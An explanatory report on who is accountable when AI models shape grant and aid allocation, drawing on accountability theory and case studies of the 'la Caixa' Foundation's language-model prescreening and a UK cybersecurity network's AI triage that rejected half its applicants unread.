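# Accountability for AI-informed grant and funding decisions: who is responsible when a model shapes allocation

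## How funding decisions are made, where models enter, and what accountability requires

Research councils, foundations, ministries, aid agencies and investment funds get more requests than their budgets can cover, so they have to choose whom to fund. Many now use a model for part of that choice, meaning a statistical or AI system that turns data about an applicant or a place into a score, label, ranking or text. Some models score research proposals. Others estimate which households are poor enough for aid, or label existing grants for cancellation.

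Accountability for funding decisions is a duty to explain and justify them to someone who can question and judge them and impose consequences. That duty is harder to assign when a model is involved. An outside company may build the model, a data team may set it up, an officer may read its scores, and a director may approve the resulting list without having seen the model or the applications it ranked lowest. An accountability gap exists if the list causes harm and nobody has to explain it, correct it or bear the consequences.

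### The stages of a funding decision

Research grants show the sequence most fully. Aid, insurance and investment go through similar steps, often with fewer people.

Staff first check eligibility, such as whether the applicant works at the right kind of institution, met the deadline and kept the budget under the ceiling. Ordinary software can check rules like these. A language model can also check rules that require reading the proposal, such as whether the project falls within the subject of the call, but applying those rules takes judgement.

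The next stage is triage, which removes some applications before full review. A model scores every application, and the funder sets a cutoff below which applications are either rejected or given a quick human check. The Spanish "la Caixa" Foundation uses this approach, with people rechecking the proposals that the models score lowest, and *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes it as apparently the first funder to do so. Triage gives a model more influence over rejections than any other stage and leaves the least evidence about them, because no reviewer assesses the removed applications in full.

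In review, people with relevant expertise assess each application on its merits. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) lists the Swiss National Science Foundation among the funders that use machine learning to match applications to reviewers. In *Use Artificial Intelligence to Analyze Government Grant Data to Reveal Science Frontiers*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that software also show reviewers how an application resembles or differs from projects the US government already funds, a comparison they now make from memory.

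A panel then ranks the reviewed applications. At this stage a model can combine the reviewers' scores, correct for harsh markers or supply its own ranking. In an aid programme the ranking may be the whole assessment, with the model ordering households by estimated poverty and the budget setting the cut-off. A director, board or minister then approves the list, often seeing the proposed awards but little about the refusals.

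Payment may come in instalments, and a model can flag a suspicious claim or trigger a payout when a measurement crosses a set value. Funders also use models to monitor results after payment. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark automatically tracks the outputs of the research it funds, and the Research Council of Norway uses AI-based methods to assess effects on society. The last stage is termination, which most grants never reach. Staff can use a model to label each active grant against a new criterion, then cancel those that fail. Grantees who lose funding this way have already hired staff and begun the work.

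### Why funders turn to models

The most pressing reason is the growing number of applications. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) gathered figures from 12 of its partner funders. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. If both figures cover the same programmes, applications grew by about a third in 2025 alone. The increases ranged from 14% for postdoctoral fellowships at the British Academy to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. If applications grow by 57% and the budget stays the same, a funder that could support one in five applicants can now support about one in eight. Budgets have not kept pace everywhere. The NIH (2026), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, reported that applications for research project grants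 kept growing in fiscal year 2025 while it made fewer new awards.

Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, RoRI's director, published the 12-funder figures in *Nature* and think that generative AI explains a good part of the growth, since the sharp increases began soon after ChatGPT launched. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reported that they concede nobody can yet pinpoint how much of the change is due to AI use. Their forecast rests on a simpler argument. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees points out that an AI agent can both write and submit an application, so sending one more takes almost no effort. Wilsdon added that early data for 2026 suggested even faster growth.

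According to the same research, only 5% of applications in 2025 fell short of the quality threshold for further consideration, compared with 20% in 2018. A funder that wants triage to cut its reviewing load by a third or a half therefore now has to reject applications that meet its own threshold, and it needs another criterion for choosing which.

Human review is also less consistent than its prestige suggests. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Jerrim and De Vries of 4,000 social science proposals, in which the correlation between reviewers was 0.2. This means that one reviewer's score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in another's, so a model does not have to be very good to match a single reviewer. But a model biased against young researchers harms all of those who apply in the same round, while a reviewer with the same bias harms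 only the few whose proposals they review.

Rees and Wilsdon want funders to put less weight on the written proposal and more on the applicant and the team. AI would profile candidates by publication impact, collaborations, range of methods and career path, and funders would shortlist from the profiles. This would reduce the advantage of a machine-written proposal. It would also change what funders reward, and RoRI warns against concentrating funds on people who have already succeeded. RoRI worked with 13 funders on three continents for *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook on responsible uses of AI. Some were already applying such tools, while others were only exploring them.

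### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can question and judge the actor, who may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only supplying information. Besides fines, consequences may include a minister's resignation or a blocked decision. An ombudsman with no power to punish may still get an agency to correct a wrong because parliament pressures the agency.

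Much of what funders do in the name of accountability falls outside this definition. Publishing an AI policy is transparency, which a forum needs but which does not by itself lead anyone to scrutinise the funder. Consulting researchers before buying a tool is participation, whereas Bovens treats accountability as something that happens after the fact. A funder can do both conscientiously and still have no obligation to answer to the applicants it refuses.

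A public research council usually answers to several forums: the ministry and parliament, the courts, auditors, the scientific profession and, more loosely, the public. These forums apply different standards, so an auditor might praise a triage tool for saving money while a court might object that the same tool produced refusals without reasons. A private foundation answers to fewer forums, and for many decisions the main one is its own board.

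Accountability in this sense differs from causation, legal liability and blame, which people often also mean by "responsible". Suppose an officer sets a triage model's cut-off too high, and the funder rejects an application that meets its own criteria. The officer's setting helped cause this false rejection (called an exclusion error in aid work), as did the vendor's training data and perhaps the applicant's wording, but causing an error does not in itself oblige anyone to explain it. Legal liability is exposure to penalties or compensation, and where the law makes it strict, a court can impose it without finding anyone careless. Blame requires more. As Zeiser (2024) sets out in *Owning Decisions*, it is fair to blame people only if they knew what they were doing and had control over it. (Zeiser, like many philosophers, uses "accountability" for blame and sanctions, a narrower sense than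 Bovens's.) An official who followed every rule can still have to give reasons before a forum, and the forum may conclude that the official acted well.

### How a gap can open

Large organisations struggled to assign responsibility long before they had models. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Each can say that someone else would have done the same. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, and no one is responsible. He recommends describing the failure more narrowly. For example, it may be impossible to say who caused an unfair funding round, but it is probably possible to say who set the cut-off without trying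 it on last year's applications.

Even so, an organisation can do more harm than any of its members did individually. Thompson therefore focuses on the design of the process, and would name overseers in advance to watch for structural faults and correct them or recommend changes. The overseers must be both independent and well informed, and he admits that these requirements are in tension. In a funding agency, the staff who understand a model best may well be those who built it or argued for buying it.

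A forum that reviews a funding decision afterwards still has to choose whom to hold accountable. Bovens describes four options. The forum can hold the organisation to account as a body, call the person at the top, treat any member as answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. He finds the individual approach the most morally adequate. It is also the most laborious, and when a model is involved it depends on a decision record that stores the model's input and output, who saw them and what they decided.

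Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn create a new problem for assigning responsibility, because people can justly be held responsible only for what they can control. An operator who follows an ordinary machine's manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. But a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither of them could predict. In Matthias's example, an adaptive lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and nobody can justly be held responsible for the missed meeting. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

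One of his examples is close to grant triage. A system for diagnosing lung cancer is meant for places without a senior pathologist, so requiring an expert to verify each diagnosis would defeat its purpose. A funder that adopts triage because reviewers are scarce has a similar problem, since having people fully check every rejection would use up the hours it hoped to save.

The rest of Matthias's argument applies less well to funding. His hardest cases involve machines that keep learning while in use, but a funder can keep a scoring model fixed for a whole round and test it beforehand on old applications. The funder may be unable to explain a particular score, but it can estimate how often the model errs. Matthias dismisses such statistical assurances because they do not rule out individual mistakes. He is right that they don't, but somebody at the funder decided that the error rate was acceptable,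 and that person can explain the decision.

Zeiser's worry fits funding better, because it concerns tools that advise the people who formally decide. Zeiser imagines Susan, a recruiter who relies on software to rank job applicants without knowing exactly how it weighs experience against other skills. Her choice expresses value judgements she never endorsed, so in that respect it is not fully hers, even if she would agree with them. A programme officer may likewise be unable to defend the weight a model gives to track record over originality, because no one at the funder decided what it should be. Zeiser proposes letting decision-makers see and endorse the values built into the tool, or adjust them.

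Sometimes the wrong person is held responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and the people behind it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generator. Operators inferred it from other readings, got it wrong and shut off pumps that were needed. Early news coverage blamed human error, although managers had for weeks tolerated the faulty pipe where the trouble began. Elish argues that the operators' share of the blame was much larger than their control, not that they did nothing wrong.

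A funding officer could approve several hundred machine-made refusals in an afternoon. Human sign-off, the rule that a named person must approve a decision before it takes effect, ensures that there is a record of who approved each one. Whether the officer also exercises judgement depends on their time, information and power to overrule the model, and on the strength of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

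Some philosophers deny that machines create a new responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, disagrees with both pessimists who want a moratorium on AI and optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because both assume the gap exists. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* adds that people locate responsibility partly by demanding reasons, so they can demand an answer before deciding who is at fault.

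Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), finds too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver is blameless, yet it would be appalling for him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it, even in part, and had a prior obligation to guard against it. The engineers, testers, regulators and users of an AI system can all meet both conditions. Responsibility does not shrink as more people share it, and each may owe a complete answer for their own part.

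Kiener's argument is more convincing than Matthias's for funding decisions, because buying a tool, choosing a cut-off and deciding not to check the rejections are ordinary choices by people an inquiry could identify. But a moral duty to answer is of little use to a refused applicant unless some forum can enforce it. If twenty people each owe an explanation, each can refer the applicant to the others. In Bovens's terms, there are plenty of actors, but the forum, or the information it would need, is more likely to be missing.

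### Why false rejections stay hidden

Suppose a funder receives 100 applications and has money for 20 awards. A full review would find that 30 applications meet its criteria. To save time, the funder has a model score all 100 and rejects the 40 with the lowest scores, including 6 of the 30 that meet the criteria.

| | Meet the criteria | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected at triage | 6 | 34 | 40 |
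| Sent to full review | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| All applications | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Reviewers read the other 60 and find 24 that meet the criteria, and the panel funds 20 of those. No one has read the 40, so the funder does not know how many of them meet the criteria and cannot work out that the model missed a fifth of the good applications. If a worse model missed 10 of the 30 good applications, reviewers would find the remaining 20 and the panel would fund them all. The funder would again make 20 awards, all to projects that meet its criteria.

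When a funder supports a weak project, it finds out through late reports, thin results and perhaps an audit, but it never sees what a refused project would have produced. Staff who adjust a model in response to the errors they notice will therefore tend to make it stricter. Refused applicants cannot supply the missing evidence either, because they see only their own applications and may not know that a model was involved.

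A funder can look for good applications among the rejections by sending a random sample of them to full review. If it draws 10 of the 40, it has about an 85% chance of catching at least one of the 6 good applications in the first case, and about a 96% chance of catching at least one of the 10 in the second. It would then have to do a quarter of the reviews that triage saved. The sample would show only how reviewers would have judged the applications, and reviewers disagree a great deal. To find out how the rejected projects would have turned out, the funder would have to fund some of them or follow those that got funding elsewhere.

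### Five questions for every case

Five facts about a funding decision show who can explain it and whether anyone can make them do so.

1. Who chose the tool? Whoever decided to use a model, and this model in particular, could have tested it first or declined it. Thompson's responsibility for design begins here.
2. Who set the criterion it applied? The criterion may lie in a written policy, but also in a prompt, a set of training data or a cut-off score. If the funder accepted the vendor's defaults, it let someone outside settle what counts as merit or need.
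3. Who looked at the cases it turned down? Only someone who reads refusals is in a position to notice a false one, and a glance at a score is much weaker than a fresh reading of the application.
4. Who signed the decision? This is the person a forum will usually call first. A signatory without the time, information or authority to change the outcome is a candidate for Elish's crumple zone.
5. Where could a refused person complain? To count as a forum in Bovens's sense, the place has to be able to obtain an explanation and judge it, with some prospect of consequences. An office that can only confirm that the funder followed its procedure may never reach the model's part in the refusal.

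The same person can appear more than once in the answers. If one official chose the tool, wrote the criterion and signed the refusals, that official is easy to identify and cannot shift the blame to anyone else, but nobody else was in a position to catch their mistakes. Dividing the work among several people adds checks, but it brings back the problem of many hands unless each person has a defined task and leaves a record of it.

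## The "la Caixa" Foundation: AI screening with two human checkers

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona is one of the largest charities in southern Europe. Its main biomedical programme pays for three-year projects led from Spain or Portugal, with up to €500,000 for a single organisation and €1 million for a consortium. It funds roughly one application in twenty. Since the 2023 round, three language models have screened the applications before peer review. When all three predict a low score, two experts look at the proposal, and if both agree with the prediction, the foundation rejects it.

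The fullest account of the system is *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024), written by people who work for the foundation and its two suppliers, SIRIS Academic and IThinkUPC. The paper describes how the foundation developed the system with the suppliers, tried it out and then adopted it. It is not an independent evaluation, but it reports the system's mistakes as well as its results.

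The foundation wanted to spare its reviewers from reading weak proposals. Ines Bouzon Arnaiz, a staff member, told *Nature* that reviewers had complained of often receiving weak and immature proposals. She added that good reviewers are hard to find and will refuse a heavy workload. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* (2025) excerpts the article.

### From flag to rejection

Staff first check each application's format. Before the foundation introduced the models, every application that passed went to remote reviewers, who score proposals from 1 to 8, and those with the best scores went on to interviews. The AI screening now comes between the format check and the remote review. The foundation calls it "content eligibility", which puts the models' work under the rules for eligibility rather than evaluation.

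Two of the models are BioLinkBERT and BioELECTRA, both pretrained on biomedical text. The third is another version of BioLinkBERT with an adapter, a small set of added layers that developers can train without retraining the whole network. All three classify documents and do not write text. The developers train them on the full texts of proposals from earlier rounds and remote reviewers' scores, leaving out personal and organisational details.

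The models learn from both weak and strong proposals, although *Nature* reported that the foundation trained the system on successful applications. They predict how remote reviewers would score a proposal, not whether it would win. In the 2020 round, interview panels moved proposals by an average of 3.79 places in rankings of 12.

The developers divide past proposals into three classes by score. For the 2023 round, the bottom class was scores below 5.54, the middle class was 5.54 to 6.19, and the top class was scores above 6.19. The system flags a new proposal only if each of its three models places it in the bottom class. In a 2022 trial, at least one model chose the bottom class for 216 proposals, at least two for 160, and all three for 116. Requiring all three to agree therefore cut the list by almost half. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated models would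 be, because all three learned from the same proposals and scores, and two share a base network.

The criterion that the models apply comes from several years of reviewers' scores, and nobody at the foundation wrote it. "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation CaixaResearch Health Call 2025* give reviewers four weighted criteria: quality of the project (30%), approach and work plan (20%), impact (25%) and team (25%). The models do not assess any of these directly. When the experts who check the flags asked what criteria the models used, the foundation answered that they had none and relied on statistical similarities to past proposals. The developers adjust the models' cut-off slightly when they retrain them each year.

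The two experts who check each flagged proposal have served on the programme's selection committees. They consider only whether there is reasonable doubt about rejecting the proposal, and do not review it in full. If either has a doubt, the proposal goes to peer review. If both agree to reject it, it is rejected, so they come closest to signing the decision, although the foundation emails the applicant the result.

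### What happened to the flagged proposals

In 2022 the foundation ran the models and the checkers alongside its normal process without letting them affect the outcome, so all 546 eligible proposals went to peer review. The system began to reject proposals in the following round.

| Round | Applications | Flagged | Reinstated by checkers | Rejected | Sent to peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
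| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 (26%) | 86, on paper only | 460, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 (36%) | 63 | 430 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 (38%) | 76 | 638 |
| 2026 | 800 | not given | not given | 78 | 721 |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Carbonell Cortés and colleagues. For 2025, "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2025) confirms the 714 applications, 76 rejections and 638 peer-reviewed proposals, 34 of which the foundation funded. The 122 flags and 46 reinstatements come from the *Nature* article and are consistent with the 76 rejections. In the foundation's *Results of the Call* (2026), the figures for that year account for all but one application, which the applicant withdrew after the models flagged it.

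The checkers overturned 38% of the flags in 2025, so they did not approve them all. The figure is this high partly because one checker's doubt is enough to overturn a flag. If the two checkers never doubted the same proposal, each would have needed to doubt only 19% of the flagged proposals on average to reach 38%.

If the test is which proposals eventually win funding, checkers can also overturn a flag without correcting a mistake. In the 2022 trial they reinstated 30 proposals, and none reached the interviews. In 2023 they reinstated 35, of which one reached the interviews and none won funding. One of the 116 proposals flagged in the 2022 trial won a grant through the normal process, although both checkers had agreed that the foundation should reject it.

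The trial also included 13 proposals that the models had not flagged, and the checkers knew some were in the pile. They agreed to discard one that later won funding. Both winning projects they turned down, this one and one that the models had flagged, were quite different from what usually succeeds in the programme. Remote reviewers had also disagreed about the flagged project because some thought its impact was too local.

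In 2025, the foundation funded 34 of the 638 proposals that reached peer review, or 5.3%. If the 76 proposals rejected before peer review had succeeded at the same rate, about four would have been funded. They would mostly have displaced other winners, because the budget was limited and only the top 18 or so in each field went to interview.

The true figure is probably lower than four. Three models and two experts had all judged these proposals weak, and even the flagged proposals that the checkers thought worth saving did badly. A 5% success rate would have produced about three winners among the 65 reinstated in 2022 and 2023, but there were none. The trial provides a more direct estimate. One of the 86 proposals that the system would have rejected won a grant, and at that rate the 2025 round would have lost about one winner. But a single case is weak evidence, and the 95% confidence interval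 runs from almost zero to about five lost winners.

Nobody can now find out, because the refused proposals never received scores. Bouzon Arnaiz told *Nature* that the system removes proposals with "no chance of being finally selected", which is a stronger claim than the foundation's trial supports.

The screening also saves only a modest amount of work. At least three experts review each proposal, so rejecting 76 early avoided at least 228 reviews, but checking the 122 flagged proposals took 244 short readings. With 284 remote reviewers in 2025, the screening spared each of them less than one review on average. After the trial, many of the checkers doubted that a programme of this size needed such a system. Some suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the first screening, as a cheaper and fairer method.

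The foundation replied that a quick reading for reasonable doubt takes much less effort than a full review, and that a larger funder could gain more from the same method. It had discussed a lottery internally and decided against one for now. It said that about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature, so a lottery at that point could not guarantee outstanding projects. It also did not want a lottery after peer review, because interviews change the ranking so much.

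### The foundation's legal and ethical reasoning

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues start from the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose requirements are human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, attention to social and environmental effects, and accountability. They judge that screening research proposals is not a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. They still adopt the Act's requirement that people overseeing a high-risk system be free to disregard or reverse its recommendations.

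Their main legal concern is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The authors argue that the screening complies because experts can reject any recommendation, making it AI-assisted rather than solely automated. Whether human review satisfies Article 22 depends partly on how heavily the reviewer relies on the machine's score.

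The ethical argument is that wrongly rejecting a good proposal does more harm than missing a weak one. If the models fail to flag a weak proposal, reviewers lose some time before turning it down, but if the models flag a good one and the checkers agree, a researcher loses the chance of a grant. The foundation therefore has people check only the flagged proposals, flags a proposal only when all the models agree, and keeps it in the competition if either checker has doubts about rejecting it. These rules all favour the applicant and are the best part of the design.

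The human checks work only if the checkers are willing to doubt the models. An expert may feel obliged to justify departing from a recommendation, but need not explain following it. The checkers raised this themselves after the trial and said that knowing an algorithm had discarded a proposal might bias them against it. They discussed not being told which proposals the models had flagged, but the foundation refused because they would then have to review every proposal properly, and the screening would no longer save work. It preferred to remind them that wrongly rejecting a proposal is worse than wrongly reinstating one.

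That reply leaves out an option that takes less work, which the foundation had already tried. Mixing some unflagged proposals into the pile without marking them would let the experts keep reading quickly and show how often they turn down proposals that later do well. In the trial, 13 such proposals were enough to expose one serious mistake.

### How past scores can carry past preferences

A model trained on earlier funding decisions can repeat their faults even when applicants' names and institutions are removed. If reviewers tended to give lower scores to proposals in awkward English, for example, the model learns to mark down new proposals with similar phrasing, however good the science. Close agreement with past reviewers is therefore not clear evidence that a model judges proposals well, because it may have learned the reviewers' prejudices along with their judgement.

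The checkers worried about this because a fairly small group of people had reviewed for the programme year after year. The foundation answered that, before the trial, it had checked past evaluations for systematic bias by features such as gender and geography and had found no evidence of it. It was also widening and rotating its pool of reviewers so that no one person's taste would count for much. These measures are reasonable, but an audit of past scores can find only the biases it tests for and has to be repeated as new scores come in.

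Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest a test that compares the share of flagged proposals led by women with the share of all applications led by women. The foundation's results pages allow a similar test, because they give a gender breakdown of the proposals eliminated at this stage, though not of those flagged. In the 2025 and 2026 rounds combined, 77 of the 667 proposals led by women were eliminated (11.5%), compared with 75 of the 837 led by men (9.0%). If the screening treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten, so it is a reason for continued monitoring but does not prove bias.

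Remote review produced a wider gap. In those two rounds, 10.8% of the reviewed proposals led by women and 15.2% of those led by men went on to interview. Differences in field or career stage might explain this, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. Either way, next year's models learn from the reviewers' scores. Outsiders also have to recalculate the foundation's success rates, because its 2025 page lists 4.7% for women and 5.0% for men, while the counts in the same table give 2.5% and 6.6%.

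The foundation told the checkers that the models may flag a good proposal for being too unlike earlier projects, and that recognising its value was their job. Yet it chooses checkers who know what kind of project the programme usually funds. That background better equips them to spot a hopeless application than to correct a preference for the familiar. The two winners they turned down in the trial were both unusual projects.

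Retraining could make this worse. Rejected proposals have no review scores, so Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect to add them to the training data as bottom-class examples. If the models and checkers wrongly reject an unconventional proposal, the next models would learn that proposals like it are bad and flag them more readily, with no reviewers' scores to correct the error. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues rely on the checkers to keep the data sound, but the checkers will already have agreed to every rejection added to it.

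The method also depends on the funder's priorities staying the same. If the foundation changed what it wanted from biomedical research, models trained on older rounds would keep applying the previous standard until enough new scores had accumulated. The foundation considered the system for its innovation programme but found that there were too few past proposals and that their formats and criteria varied too much.

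### Reasons and appeals

Science|Business, a news service covering research policy, objected that language models cannot explain their decisions and only compare a proposal's language with that of earlier ones. The foundation's developers partly address this by running the models on each section of a proposal separately, and then on the full text with one section left out at a time. They chart the results to show which sections are strong or weak. In one published example, the summary of existing research raised a proposal's score most, and the section on ethical and social issues lowered it.

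Such a chart shows which parts of the text affected the models' output but not what was wrong with them. An applicant told that the ethics section lowered the score would not know whether it missed a real issue or only used unusual wording, and so would have nothing specific to dispute. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call explainability the system's major limitation. *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025), written by two of the foundation's staff, lists a project on explaining the screening among the plans for 2025, along with public access to the algorithm.

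According to the 2024 paper, applicants could not contest a rejection once the checkers had confirmed it, and they could not revise the proposal in response to feedback and resubmit it. The paper describes this as its major point of concern. It acknowledges that applicants could not appeal against ordinary peer review or eligibility checks either, but argues that the new screening is different because the checkers read superficially and have an incentive to agree with the models. It concludes that the foundation should create a way to appeal, and includes one among its conditions for responsible use.

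The rules for the 2025 round, published around the same time, place the AI screening and its two checkers within the eligibility process and cite the paper as the description of how it works. Under the next clause, dismissed applicants receive an email and "no redress or appeal procedure will be admitted." In that round, the ban on appeals therefore covered proposals that the models had flagged, and the 76 rejected applicants had no way to complain within the procedure.

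The same sentence appears in "la Caixa" Foundation's evaluation guide for a different programme, the HealthCare Research Call, where it applies to a formal check by staff. The guide's description of that check does not mention AI screening, so the sentence is not evidence about appeals against the biomedical programme's models in later rounds. "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) for the biomedical programme again promises an email to dismissed applicants and does not mention an appeal.

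The penalty for rejection has grown. The 2025 rules guaranteed that people whose proposals were rejected at the eligibility stage could apply again the next year. "la Caixa" Foundation's *Convocatoria 2026* (2025) ended this guarantee for content eligibility, the stage where the Foundation uses the models. The leader of a proposal rejected there may not lead another in the following round. The same applies to the principal investigators at partner institutions, and a consortium can have several. The 2027 call applies the ban to people rejected in 2026 and extends it to the round after.

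The foundation already banned applicants for one year if their proposals scored below 5.50 in peer review, and it is raising that threshold to 6.00 for proposals submitted to the 2027 call. Those applicants at least received a full assessment from three experts. Someone rejected at content eligibility now faces the same ban after two short readings by experts who knew that the models had flagged the proposal.

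## A British research network that let AI reject half its applicants

In 2026 CRANE, a British network of cybersecurity researchers, used an AI tool to reject half of the proposals in a funding call. Nobody read the rejected proposals, whereas at the "la Caixa" Foundation two experts read every proposal that the models flag. Academics protested, and CRANE agreed to review all the applications again.

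### From the call to the reassessment

CRANE describes itself as a network that aims to strengthen cybersecurity research in the UK. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, gave CRANE a grant that includes money to award to other researchers. CRANE (2026) published the main call of its first phase on 15 June, offering about £580,000 for pilot projects of up to nine months. The maximum grant was £50,000, so the budget would cover at least 11 projects.

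To keep the number of applications down, CRANE let each member lead only one proposal and take part in two. It also required applicants to register a title, keywords and a budget range by 13 July, 18 days before full proposals were due. CRANE said this would speed up the review. It therefore had a rough idea of the workload before the deadline, and some time to recruit more reviewers or warn applicants that it might not be able to read everything.

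One of the call's three themes was the use of AI in decision-making. CRANE's suggested topics for it included ways to avoid automation bias and keep meaningful human control, so some applicants whose proposals went through the AI triage may well have been applying to study its risks.

CRANE expected to announce the results by 11 September. Two weeks after that date, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had removed half of the proposals before any person saw them. On 5 October, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had committed to reviewing all the applications again, which also reopened the results of those that had passed the triage.

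As of early December 2026, CRANE does not appear to have announced the outcome of the second review. The timetable on its web page for the call, *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, has projects starting between October and December and ending by June 2027, which leaves little room for a full second review.

### What CRANE had told applicants

CRANE warned applicants in its call document that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals". It also said that reviewers would be accountable within CRANE for their reviews, and that the members of the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. On a quick reading, these assurances seem to make a person responsible for every result.

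Neither assurance covers a proposal that the tool rejected. No reviewer received it, so there was no review to be accountable for. The panel considers applications after review, so it did not rank the proposal either. CRANE could therefore keep both promises and have nobody accountable for half of its decisions.

Other parts of the call document are harder to reconcile with what happened. CRANE said that reviewers and panel members would assess applications against seven criteria, including novelty, deliverability and value for money, and that the panel would also identify applications that were not fundable. A tool that rejects half the applications does much of that job before the panel meets.

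CRANE did not mention that the AI's assessment might also be the final one, so an applicant could easily have taken "initial assessment" to mean an eligibility check or a summary for the reviewers. This weakens any argument by CRANE that the phrase gave fair notice.

CRANE also promised to keep proposals confidential, sharing them only with its management team and peer reviewers, and to use AI only in ways consistent with that duty. Whether it could keep this promise depends on where the tool ran. The text would stay inside the network if the model ran on CRANE's own computers, but a commercial service might send it to another company. The call document did not name a tool, so applicants could not weigh this risk before submitting unpublished ideas about security.

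CRANE also promised to keep a record of the decision-making process until March 2030. If that record includes the tool's instructions, its outputs and the cut-off, an investigator could still reconstruct how applicants were rejected. Rejected applicants had no stated right to see the record. The call document gave an email address for questions but described no appeal process.

Responsibility also stayed with CRANE as a body. CRANE reserved the option of using AI and kept discretion over the final funding decisions, but it did not name anyone who would choose the tool, write its instructions or decide how many proposals it should reject. Whoever made those choices would have the most influence over the rejections, yet their duty to explain them was less clearly assigned than that of reviewers, who were individually accountable for their reviews.

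### The chain from UKRI to EPSRC to CRANE

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the public body that brings together seven research councils, the innovation agency Innovate UK and Research England, which funds English universities. One of the councils, EPSRC, gave CRANE a grant. CRANE then ran a competition with its own submission portal, its own reviewers and a panel drawn from its leadership team and advisory board. CRANE would fund successful applicants under terms adapted from EPSRC's.

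A national council has good reason to delegate to a specialist network, which knows its field and can make small awards that would be expensive for the council to administer. But delegation creates Thompson's problem of many hands, with organisations in place of officials. CRANE ran the tool, EPSRC had funded CRANE to run competitions, and UKRI set the general rules for assessment, so each could plausibly send a refused applicant to another.

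CRANE followed some of UKRI's rules but took a different approach to AI. It applied UKRI's test of which institutions can receive grants and expected grant holders to follow UKRI's open access policy. It also promised confidentiality and process norms "broadly consistent with EPSRC practice".

UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* allows reviewers and panellists to use generative AI only to polish the language of their reviews. They must not enter any part of an application into it, or use it to understand, summarise or evaluate the content.

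The policy probably did not apply to CRANE's call, unless the terms of CRANE's own grant required it. UKRI applies the policy to "UKRI funding opportunities" and does not mention networks that pass its money on. The call document lists CRANE as the funder, acting under an EPSRC grant.

Applicants have a better argument from CRANE's promise to "broadly" follow EPSRC's norms. EPSRC is part of UKRI, which barred its assessors from using generative AI to evaluate applications. Using such a tool to reject half of the proposals would be a large departure from that practice, even allowing for the qualifier. CRANE could answer that it disclosed the departure in the same document.

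Even if the policy did apply, it would have two further gaps. It covers only generative AI, so a funder would not break it by using a classifier like the ones at "la Caixa", which produce a label and no text. Its prohibitions are also addressed to assessors, and an organisation that runs a tool before any reviewer is involved may not count as one. UKRI's penalties for misuse also fall mainly on individuals, who can lose their place as reviewers or the right to apply. The policy deals well with a reviewer who secretly pastes a proposal into a chatbot, but it gives little guidance on a funder that makes a chatbot part of its official procedure.

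UKRI could close these gaps by attaching a condition to every grant whose holder can award money to others. The condition could extend UKRI's rules on AI to the holder's competitions, cover every kind of model, and name an office at the research council to hear complaints. EPSRC is well placed to hear complaints about CRANE because CRANE depends on its money and must account to it for how the grant is spent.

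In the end, the press provided the forum, and CRANE changed course ten days after the first article, which is faster than most appeals. But this depended on a reporter's interest and on applicants established enough in their field to complain publicly. Someone rejected by a less visible funder could not count on either.

### UKRI's own plans for triage

In the same month as the protest, UKRI announced eight changes to its grant assessment, starting in October 2026. It wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) reports that UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, told MPs the organisation had "gulped" when he set the target.

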